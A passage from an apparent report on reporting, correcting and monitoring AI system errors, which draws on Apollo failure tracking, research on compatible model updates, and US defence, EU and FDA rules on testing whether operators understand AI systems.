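NASA and its contractors recorded more than 50,000 hardware problems during the Apollo programme, peaking at 1,800 a month in late 1966. NASA had a rule that no flight could leave with an unresolved or unexplained problem (Adams, 1974, *Apollo Experience Report*).

The early system lost some reports. Contractors recorded failures on computer tapes, but NASA could never get current information from the tapes, and nobody collected the failures in one place. Contractors didn't have to tell NASA about a dented tank or contamination, because these didn't count as failures. NASA later widened the definition to "problems" and had central offices track them. Contractors had to report anything that might affect safety within 24 hours. If the same problem could be dangerous in similar hardware, the supplier had to recommend limits on using that hardware until the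 investigation was over.

NASA classed a problem as *closed* when it agreed with the supplier's account of the cause and the supplier had acted to prevent a recurrence. It classed a problem as *explained* when the supplier made no change but showed that the mission could safely go ahead even if the problem recurred. For an explained problem, the supplier had to state whether anyone could detect it during the mission, what effect it would have and what workaround to use.

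By this definition, the aerial-image aid's errors on partly hidden vehicles are an explained problem, because its developers accept them and rely on analysts to check by hand. NASA also wanted assurance that explanations relying on backups did not undermine each other, and the aid's developers need the same assurance. In every 1,000 images, analysts have to check 100 with partly hidden vehicles and perhaps another 60 with long shadows. Either set of checks may be reasonable alone, but an analyst with time for only 100 checks can't complete both.

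Adams suggested that later programmes rank problems by how critical the equipment was, and investigate less critical equipment in response to trends instead of individual problems. Users of AI systems often have to rely on trends, because they meet too many errors to investigate each one. If a system is 90% accurate, fifty analysts who each handle 200 images a day would meet about 1,000 errors a day.

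### What each step needs for an AI error

*Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025), from the US Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, recommends that one technical organisation run the loop of reporting and correcting failures, and that each failure analysis have a deadline. It also recommends that management receive an automatic alert when an analysis is overdue or a correction doesn't work. The guidance says the loop is effective only if failure reports are complete and accurate.

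This advice also suits AI systems, but some steps are harder because an AI error may not recur even on the same input, whereas an engineer can reproduce a valve's leak on a test bench.

| Step | What it needs when the failure is an AI error |
|---|---|
| Report | The input, the output and what the operator did, plus the software version and settings; for an agent, also its steps, tools and memory |
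| Reproduce | Many runs on the same input, then runs on similar inputs |
| Find the cause | A condition that predicts the error on new cases, or a fault in the data, instructions or surrounding software |
| Correct | A change to the model, its permitted use, its warnings or the working procedure |
| Verify | Enough runs to show that the failure is rarer, and a check of cases that were right before |
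| Tell operators | What has changed, what to do now and which old habits to drop |
| Close | A named person's confirmation that the other steps are complete, or the reason for accepting a failure that remains |

Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept in 5% of its runs of a task. A developer who repeats the task once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss the operator's report. The developer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Each run also has to start from the same files and memory. The software should save these automatically, because the operator can't reconstruct them afterwards.

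A learned model usually has no broken part to replace, so its developers look for a condition that predicts the error and check whether the prediction holds on new cases, as in the retests of agent failures. Some causes are outside the model, such as a dirty camera lens or an ambiguous instruction, and these are often easier to correct.

After a correction, another 59 runs without a wrong deletion would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.5% would take about 600 such runs, by the rule of three.

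### Why operators under-report

Operators can report only the errors they notice. An operator who accepts 60% of a system's errors can report at most 40% of them, and those who over-rely on the system most will report the least. A fall in reports may therefore mean that the system has improved or that operators have stopped checking its output.

Seeded failures can help distinguish the two. If analysts report three of 20 seeded errors, there are probably about seven real errors for each one they report. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeded errors, the true number could be anywhere from about three to 30.

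Operators also have reasons not to report errors they do notice. Reporting takes time, and analysts may think an error they caught by hand is too minor to mention, or fear blame for one they missed. People who never hear what happened to their last report have little reason to write another. Even a willing reporter may leave out the important detail, as the Lion Air captain apparently did with the stabiliser.

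Aviation addresses the fear of blame with confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names, then sends out alerts about hazards and publishes a regular bulletin of lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Because most reports are voluntary, their number doesn't show how common a problem is.

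AI incident reporting in 2026 is scattered. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so it mostly contains failures that attracted attention. The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Developers also publish some failures themselves. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes (cited in Richard et al.).

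None of these channels is designed for a bank employee who passed on a wrong loan summary and wants to report it without risking punishment. An employer can provide such a channel by sending reports to a team that doesn't manage the people who write them. A single button could save the document, the summary and the software version. The team should also reply to each report. On Apollo, staff at the launch site received copies of the documents that resolved the problems they had reported.

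### Measuring whether corrections work

If corrections are working, failures should become less frequent as the hours of use add up. Engineers call this reliability growth, and often model it as

N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours. The constant λ sets the scale, and β shows the trend. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer; if it equals 1, their rate is constant; if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent.

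The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1). The mean time between failures is one divided by this rate, which simplifies to t / (βN(t)).

Suppose a system fails ten times in its first 100 hours and β is 0.6. Then λ is about 0.63, and the model predicts the following:

| Hours of use | Expected failures so far | Mean time between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 17 hours |
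| 1,000 | About 40 | About 42 hours |
| 8,800 | About 147 | About 100 hours |

Ten times as much use makes the system only about two and a half times as reliable. A manager who needs 100 hours between failures can see from the curve that reaching that target will take almost 9,000 hours at the present rate of correction, and may decide to restrict the system's use instead.

Under-reporting can make reliability growth look much better than it is. Suppose operators report all of the first ten failures but only half of the next 30. The records then contain 25 failures by 1,000 hours, and a curve through the two totals gives a β of about 0.4. The mean time between failures appears to be about 100 hours when it is really 42.

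Projecting the curve forward also assumes that repairs do not create new failures. That assumption is often reasonable for a machine, since replacing a leaking seal on a pump seldom makes a distant valve stick. Retraining a model can violate it because the same internal numbers produce all the model's answers. Changing them to correct errors on partly hidden vehicles can also change the answers for vehicles in clear view. After retraining, developers should start a new curve unless tests show that the old one still applies.

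### Updates that break what operators have learned

An update can make a system more accurate overall but introduce errors where operators have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a program's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces the program, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may follow bad advice.

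They measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Suppose developers test an updated version of the aerial-image aid on the same 1,000 images as the old one:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
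| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The score is 870/900, or 0.967. The update corrects 60 errors and creates 30.

Whether analysts benefit depends on which images these changes affect and whether anyone tells them. Suppose the update corrects all 40 errors on partly hidden vehicles and 20 on vehicles in clear view, but introduces 30 new errors, all on vehicles in clear view. Analysts who aren't told, and so still check partly hidden vehicles and accept everything else, earn 2.2 points per image, down from 2.4 before the update, even though the aid is now more accurate. If they learn that they can accept the answers on partly hidden vehicles too, they earn 2.6.

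If the 30 new errors had been on partly hidden vehicles, analysts who still checked those images would have caught them. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a local form of compatibility, which considers only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. The overall score is more practical for a system with many users because their mental models differ.

An experiment tested the effect of updates using the game with the AI adviser Marvin, described earlier. Players completed 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, the pattern narrowed, for example from blue squares to only small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

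Players did better after a compatible update. But when an update made Marvin more accurate and also introduced new kinds of errors, players scored lower than those whose Marvin had not changed. These players' performance fell after the update, then settled as they learned the new pattern of errors. Operators of a system that fails less often than Marvin might take much longer to recover.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

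Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better every time, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new program made mistakes on 60% of the cases that the old one had handled correctly.

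The researchers proposed adding a penalty for new errors. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a loss L, which measures how badly its predictions match the right answers. They replaced it with

L_c = L + λ_c D

where D equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. (This λ_c is unrelated to the λ in the reliability growth model.) If λ_c is 1, mistakes on cases the old model got right count double. Developers can raise λ_c to get fewer new errors, usually at some cost in performance.

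In the three prediction tasks, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but further improvements in compatibility reduced performance more. Two alternatives that trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities did worse, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

Developers could instead retrain users. Bansal and colleagues point out that retraining after frequent updates would take up a lot of users' time, and a change in the error boundary may be too complicated to summarise. Retraining and compatible updates work together, since a more compatible update leaves users with less to relearn.

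### New errors in updated language models

Language model researchers call a new error of this kind a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor answered "howler monkey". The paper's negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score, so the aerial-image aid's rate would be 3.3%.

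*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, reports negative flips in many language model updates, at rates above 60% in some comparisons. Summarising tasks produced many flips, partly because summary scores register even small changes. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The researchers also trained an adapter, a small addition to the new model, that reduced negative flips by up to 40% while mostly preserving the performance gain.

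A test that asks each question once can't separate lasting changes from random variation. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked four models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The models formed two pairs, each with an older and a newer version.

| Update | Change in overall accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse | Subject that lost ground |
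|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | Physics |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | Law |

A physicist who switched to Llama 3.1 because of its higher overall score would probably have got worse answers. The evidence that Qwen got worse is weaker, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many questions with worse answers.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with a test that asked each question once. The single test missed 42% of the questions whose accuracy had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Three answers per question would have given fairly stable results, so developers can avoid much of this problem with only two more answers per question.

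If software could predict negative flips, it could send risky questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs across six updates, including the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while differences between the versions helped more often with harder mathematics and computer code.

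They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. The old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right, so only one of the three examples they discuss produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse. Both studies used models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, whose rates may differ.

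### Choosing a correction and explaining it

Retraining is only one way to deal with a failure. The table compares it with three others, using the aerial-image aid as the example.

| Correction | Main drawback | What to tell operators |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | It may create new errors | Which warnings no longer apply, and where new errors have appeared |
| Restrict use, for example by blocking snowy images | Operators also lose the right answers | Which cases the aid no longer handles, and who handles them instead |
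| Add a warning about partly hidden vehicles | It works only if analysts notice the condition and act on it | How to recognise the condition, how often the aid fails and what to do |
| Change the procedure so that a second analyst checks | It takes time and may create new failures | The new steps, the reason for them and what to do when time is short |

An organisation can restrict use or issue a warning within hours, while retraining and testing may take weeks. For a serious failure, it makes sense to restrict use first and lift the restriction only after verifying a longer-term correction. A new procedure needs testing too. The Patriot crews' standby rule, for example, contributed to a second shootdown.

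People often forget to withdraw old warnings. In the example above, an analyst who goes on checking partly hidden vehicles after the update gives up 0.4 points per image. A useful notice would therefore cover both what improved and what got worse:

> Version 5 replaces version 4 on Monday. It made no errors on 100 partly hidden vehicles, so you can stop checking these by hand. It was wrong on 70 of 900 images of vehicles in clear view, including 30 that version 4 got right. We don't yet know what those 30 have in common. Please report any errors you find.

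Examples can help operators judge an update, if the developer chooses them well. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of an agent in a simple computer game. The agent changed after each of five rounds of corrections. One group received only a notice of the change, while the others saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

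The researchers told all participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. When an update had made it worse overall, participants who compared the two versions on the game board they had just corrected still chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board on which the versions' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

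For the aerial-image aid, developers could show analysts images on which the old and new versions disagree. A few striking examples might give the wrong impression of the update, so they should also report that it corrected 60 errors and introduced 30 new ones. The study used a simple game and people who were not professional operators, so developers should test this approach with their own users.

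### Trials, staged release and monitoring

Developers can try an update by running it on real cases while operators continue to use the old version, which is often called a shadow trial. Nobody acts on the new answers, but developers can compare them with the right ones and calculate the compatibility score. A shadow trial can't show how operators will respond to the new version. Developers also learn less about an agent this way, because it isn't allowed to act and they can't see how it responds to the results of its actions.

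In a staged release, a few operators use the update first, and more receive it if nothing goes wrong. The first stage has to last long enough for rare failures to appear. Suppose an update introduces an error on one image in 1,000, and two analysts handle a combined 400 images a day. They need about 3,000 images, or seven or eight working days, to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such error. If they notice only 40% of these errors, they need about 7,500 images, or 19 working days, to have the same chance of noticing one.

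Before the release, someone should decide which results will stop it and who can restore the old version. Restoring it also requires operators to return to their old habits. While both versions are in use, the screen should show analysts which one they are using, because advice about one version may be wrong for the other.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the update. The organisation could take 100 random images a week and have someone independently work out the right answers. If the aid is normally wrong on 10% of images, the number of errors in each sample would usually vary by chance between 4 and 16. Twenty errors would be a clear warning, but a rise in the true error rate from 10% to 13% could go unnoticed for weeks.

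The organisation should also monitor the images themselves. If the share showing partly hidden vehicles rises from 10% to 40%, managers can assign more analysts before the errors accumulate. Counting how often analysts override the aid takes less work, but the count is as hard to interpret as the number of reports they file.

### Agents that change without an update

When an agent's memory changes its behaviour, there is no release date on which to run tests or notify operators. Richard and colleagues therefore want the monitoring of agents in use to include new baseline measurements and checks for whether their goals have drifted. They divide the work on an agent's stability into discrimination, diagnosis and correction.

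Suppose an agent normally completes about 45 of 50 standard tasks. Its score would usually vary between 41 and 49 by chance, so a fall to 38 suggests that something has changed. If restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory brings the score back up, the team can look for the newer entry responsible. The team should run these tests on a copy of the agent and then delete it, because the working agent might remember the tasks and do better on them next time.

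The team could correct the fault by restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory, but this would also erase anything useful the agent had learned since. An agent that orders supplies might lose a warehouse's new address, for example. Its operators need to know the date of the restored copy so they can re-enter later changes and review orders the agent placed while the faulty entry was in its memory.

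A weekly test is also too slow for some failures. Richard and colleagues note that when agents delegate work to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. If an agent can send an order within seconds, a separate program has to block orders that break a written rule. The operator needs to know which orders the program checks, because the operator still has to catch mistakes in the rest.

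## What rules require and what testing offices do

Some organisations train and test their operators voluntarily, and others do so because a rule requires it. Some rules only require a developer to inform operators about a system's limits, for example in a manual. Others require someone to show, by testing, that operators understand those limits. Boeing sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the second 737 MAX crash, so it might well have satisfied a rule that only required it to inform operators.

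### What US defence guidance asks testers to measure

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests a system in two stages. Developmental testing finds problems while engineers are still building the system and can fix them. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions.

For the first stage, the Department of Defense published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. The guidebook's advice on operators comes mainly from a 2024 framework for human-systems testing by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The framework covers 13 concepts, and the table applies five of them to the invented aerial-image aid.

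| Concept | What testers should do | Example for the aerial-image aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out what operators believe about the system and how well this lets them predict it | Ask analysts which images the aid will get wrong |
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limitations | Check whether analysts know about partly hidden vehicles and snow |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance | Compare trust on clear images with trust on partly hidden vehicles |
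| Workload | Measure it at normal and abnormal levels | Repeat the test while urgent requests arrive |
| Training quality | Assess training on typical operators, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews | Use analysts from ordinary shifts |

The framework measures calibration by how much operators rely on the system, so a trust questionnaire alone isn't enough. The CDAO admits that some measures don't exist yet. For instance, it knew of no ready-made way to measure whether an AI system's explanations help people make better decisions.

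The guidebook also advises testers to look at what a contract rewards. In its example, a company developing a chemical weapons detector is paid more if the detector catches a higher share of attacks. The company will train the detector to avoid missing any, which tends to increase false alarms, perhaps so much that soldiers can't use it. Training the soldiers to trust the detector wouldn't solve the problem, because they would be right to distrust it.

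According to the guidebook, an aircraft usually performs worse near known limits, such as a maximum altitude, so its manual can state those limits briefly. A learned system, however, may fail at scattered points throughout its normal range. The guidebook calls finding these problem regions and describing them concisely to operators and decision makers a new challenge.

Testers who follow this advice will show whether operators understand the system, but programme managers are not required to follow it. The guidebook also says little about language models. It describes the testing of generative AI, which produces text, images or other media, as still in its infancy, and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions.

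### A binding rule that leaves out language models

Operational testers do have a binding rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024, together with its parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual applies to the armed services and the rest of the department. Their test agencies must collect data to judge whether an AI-enabled system is effective and suitable, and this judgement has to take into account:

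- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
- whether the instructions and other resources that users receive are good enough.

The first two items require evidence of understanding, and the third covers the information that operators receive. To meet this rule, an agency testing the aerial-image aid would have to find out whether analysts could predict the aid's errors and respond to them, not just confirm that they had a leaflet about partly hidden vehicles.

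Because test evidence can go out of date, the manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. Testers must make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly. Some test data must stay hidden from the developer so that nobody can tune the system to pass.

However, the manual sets no pass mark for operators. Testers must evaluate how well users predict the system, but a system whose users predict it badly can still go into service if the responsible official accepts the result. The list also includes the "existence of confidence" between the user and the system. An analyst who confidently accepts every answer would do well on that item, even though the confidence is misplaced for partly hidden vehicles.

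The largest gap is that the manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, as they would train the aerial-image aid. Its provisions therefore do not protect an officer who uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports, although that officer may find the system's errors harder to predict than the analyst finds those of the image aid.

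Practice may also lag behind the manual. Nine months after the manual took effect, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) said in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing had focused on the technology's performance and not on how the technology fits together with its operators. Their statement was a general judgement in a research presentation, not an audit of test reports.

### Fewer overseers and a faster schedule

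The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' test agencies and reports independently on major weapons. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. The services' agencies still run the tests, so the cut fell mainly on the people who check their plans and results.

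On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) now aims to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The manual's provisions on operators are departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive them, although the strategy doesn't single them out.

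The 30-day target applies to the most advanced models, which are mostly generative. The manual excludes these models, and the guidebook leaves them for later. The department therefore has a deadline for giving the models to operators, but neither document gives a settled procedure for finding out whether operators understand how the models fail.

The strategy also requires the CDAO to track how quickly AI systems reach users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. As with operators A and B, usage figures alone can't show whether people rely on a system wisely. Mission effect is a better measure if it includes the harm from errors that people accept as well as the time saved.

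In June 2026, the President replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security with a new one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does contain duties on testing and training, though. It says that agencies shall implement rigorous testing, and it set these deadlines:

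| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and review it every year afterwards |
| 3 October 2026 | Develop and implement a curriculum so that relevant staff know AI's capabilities and limitations |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard methods for testing AI in national security for review |

The memorandum's curriculum requirement means that people must be trained, which goes further than sending them a document. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to test what they have learned, and knowing about AI's limitations in general may not help an officer predict the errors of a particular system. The test methods could fill the gap left by the manual if they cover generative AI and its operators, but the memorandum doesn't require them to cover either. It also allows some of the methods to remain secret.

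The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Its "Responsible AI" policy is meant to make these systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the individual services and agencies carry it out. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so one person is now responsible for both AI safeguards and removing obstacles to AI.

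The CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). With 378 reported uses, that is one person for every 126. That ratio overstates the shortage, because the services have their own staff for this work, but three people can't examine that many uses in any depth.

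The department's council for coordinating Responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the GAO report described in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that talking with the others would have helped solve. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how the others worked while it was setting up its own rules. If one service learns how a model fails but has no forum for sharing this, operators elsewhere may have to discover the same failure themselves.

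GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations. Neither directly concerns operators, and the report's findings are about staffing and coordination, not how many errors operators accept.

### Learning by use or testing first

Officials argue that slow testing is risky too, because operators go without useful tools while they wait. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called testing and other barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the board, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy calls for putting AI in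 operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and updating the system faster than an enemy can adapt. It states that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended.

The history of Patriot gives this view some support, because most user feedback came too late to change the design. The 2025 guidebook also recommends putting AI in front of its users early and often.

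Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the department has not built up its capacity to evaluate the systems it fields. In May 2026, for example, it went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities or staff. They argue that a 30-day deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

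They overstate their case against the June memorandum when they say it requires new models to be deployed within a month. Its public text contains no such deadline; the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. They also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable. It does assign named officials to write test methods, but it neither specifies who will test each model nor provides money for the work.

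Fielding a model whose failures have not been mapped can lead operators to distrust it, but Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators too deferential, as Patriot crews were. Usage figures would not reveal this deference, though they would reveal distrust.

The officials' case depends on whether operators can learn how a model fails by using it. Players of the Marvin game learned this way, getting feedback after every choice, but the StarCraft players needed a tutorial and replays. An officer who accepts a wrong intelligence summary may not find out for months, or ever. Learning by use is therefore most plausible for tasks with quick and clear feedback, such as writing software that either runs or doesn't, and least plausible for choosing targets.

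A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

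A partial compromise between the two sides could fit within the 30 days, since ten working days are enough to test a group of 50 analysts with seeded errors. But the testers would first have to find a failure worth seeding, and Kane and Chaudhry say nobody has the staff to do that. They would also have to repeat the exercise after each new model. If a supplier released one every two months, operators would have to learn a new error boundary six times a year.

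### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its main provisions on operators cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants.

Article 13 requires a company that sells a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state how accurate the system is, which known or foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. For a loan-scoring program, the instructions could include something close to a behaviour description, for example that the program is wrong more often about self-employed applicants. The information must also be clear and relevant to the organisation using the system, so a long list of test scores would not be enough.

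Article 14 also requires the company to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The Act explicitly requires that they also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

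None of these articles requires anyone to test whether the overseers understand the system. A bank could give its loan officers a course and record that they attended. If a regulator later questioned their competence, results from a test with seeded errors would be much better evidence than an attendance list, but the Act leaves that choice to the bank. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

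For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But if both see the same blurred image beside the same high-confidence match, they may make the same mistake, as the two Patriot batteries did.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under this timetable, a European bank does not yet have to meet any of these requirements for its loan officers.

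### Human factors testing of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring manufacturers to show that users understand a product. Its regulations require manufacturers to validate that a device meets its users' needs. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), an FDA guidance document, explains how to do this with a human factors test. The guidance isn't binding, but FDA reviewers expect these test results when a user's mistake could cause serious harm.

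The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and has them carry out these tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions. If real users will receive training, the participants receive the same training and then wait some time before the test, so that they can forget some of it. Testers record mistakes and near misses, ask questions to test important knowledge that they can't observe directly, and interview participants about why each mistake happened.

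This method avoids several weaknesses of the other rules. The participants are ordinary users who have to act, not just say that they understand, and the manufacturer has to explain every serious mistake. If the design caused the mistake, the manufacturer is expected to change the design before resorting to a warning.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but too few to measure how often they happen. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it. If all 15 complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Testers use the same calculation for a machine that passes every test.

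What a test of an AI device shows depends largely on which tasks the manufacturer calls critical. Suppose a program marks possible tumours on scans. If the critical task is to find and read the program's result, radiologists can pass without ever seeing a wrong result. If the critical task is to notice a tumour that the program has missed, the test has to deliberately include such misses. The second test reveals far more about over-reliance, so a reviewer who wants that evidence should check that the critical tasks include rejecting wrong output.

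Some advisory software is not subject to this test. A 2016 US law exempts certain programs that make recommendations to doctors from being classed as medical devices. Among other conditions, the program must be meant to let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the program. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The law in effect treats the doctor's ability to check as a safeguard, although people in the spacecraft experiments sometimes checked without noticing the error.
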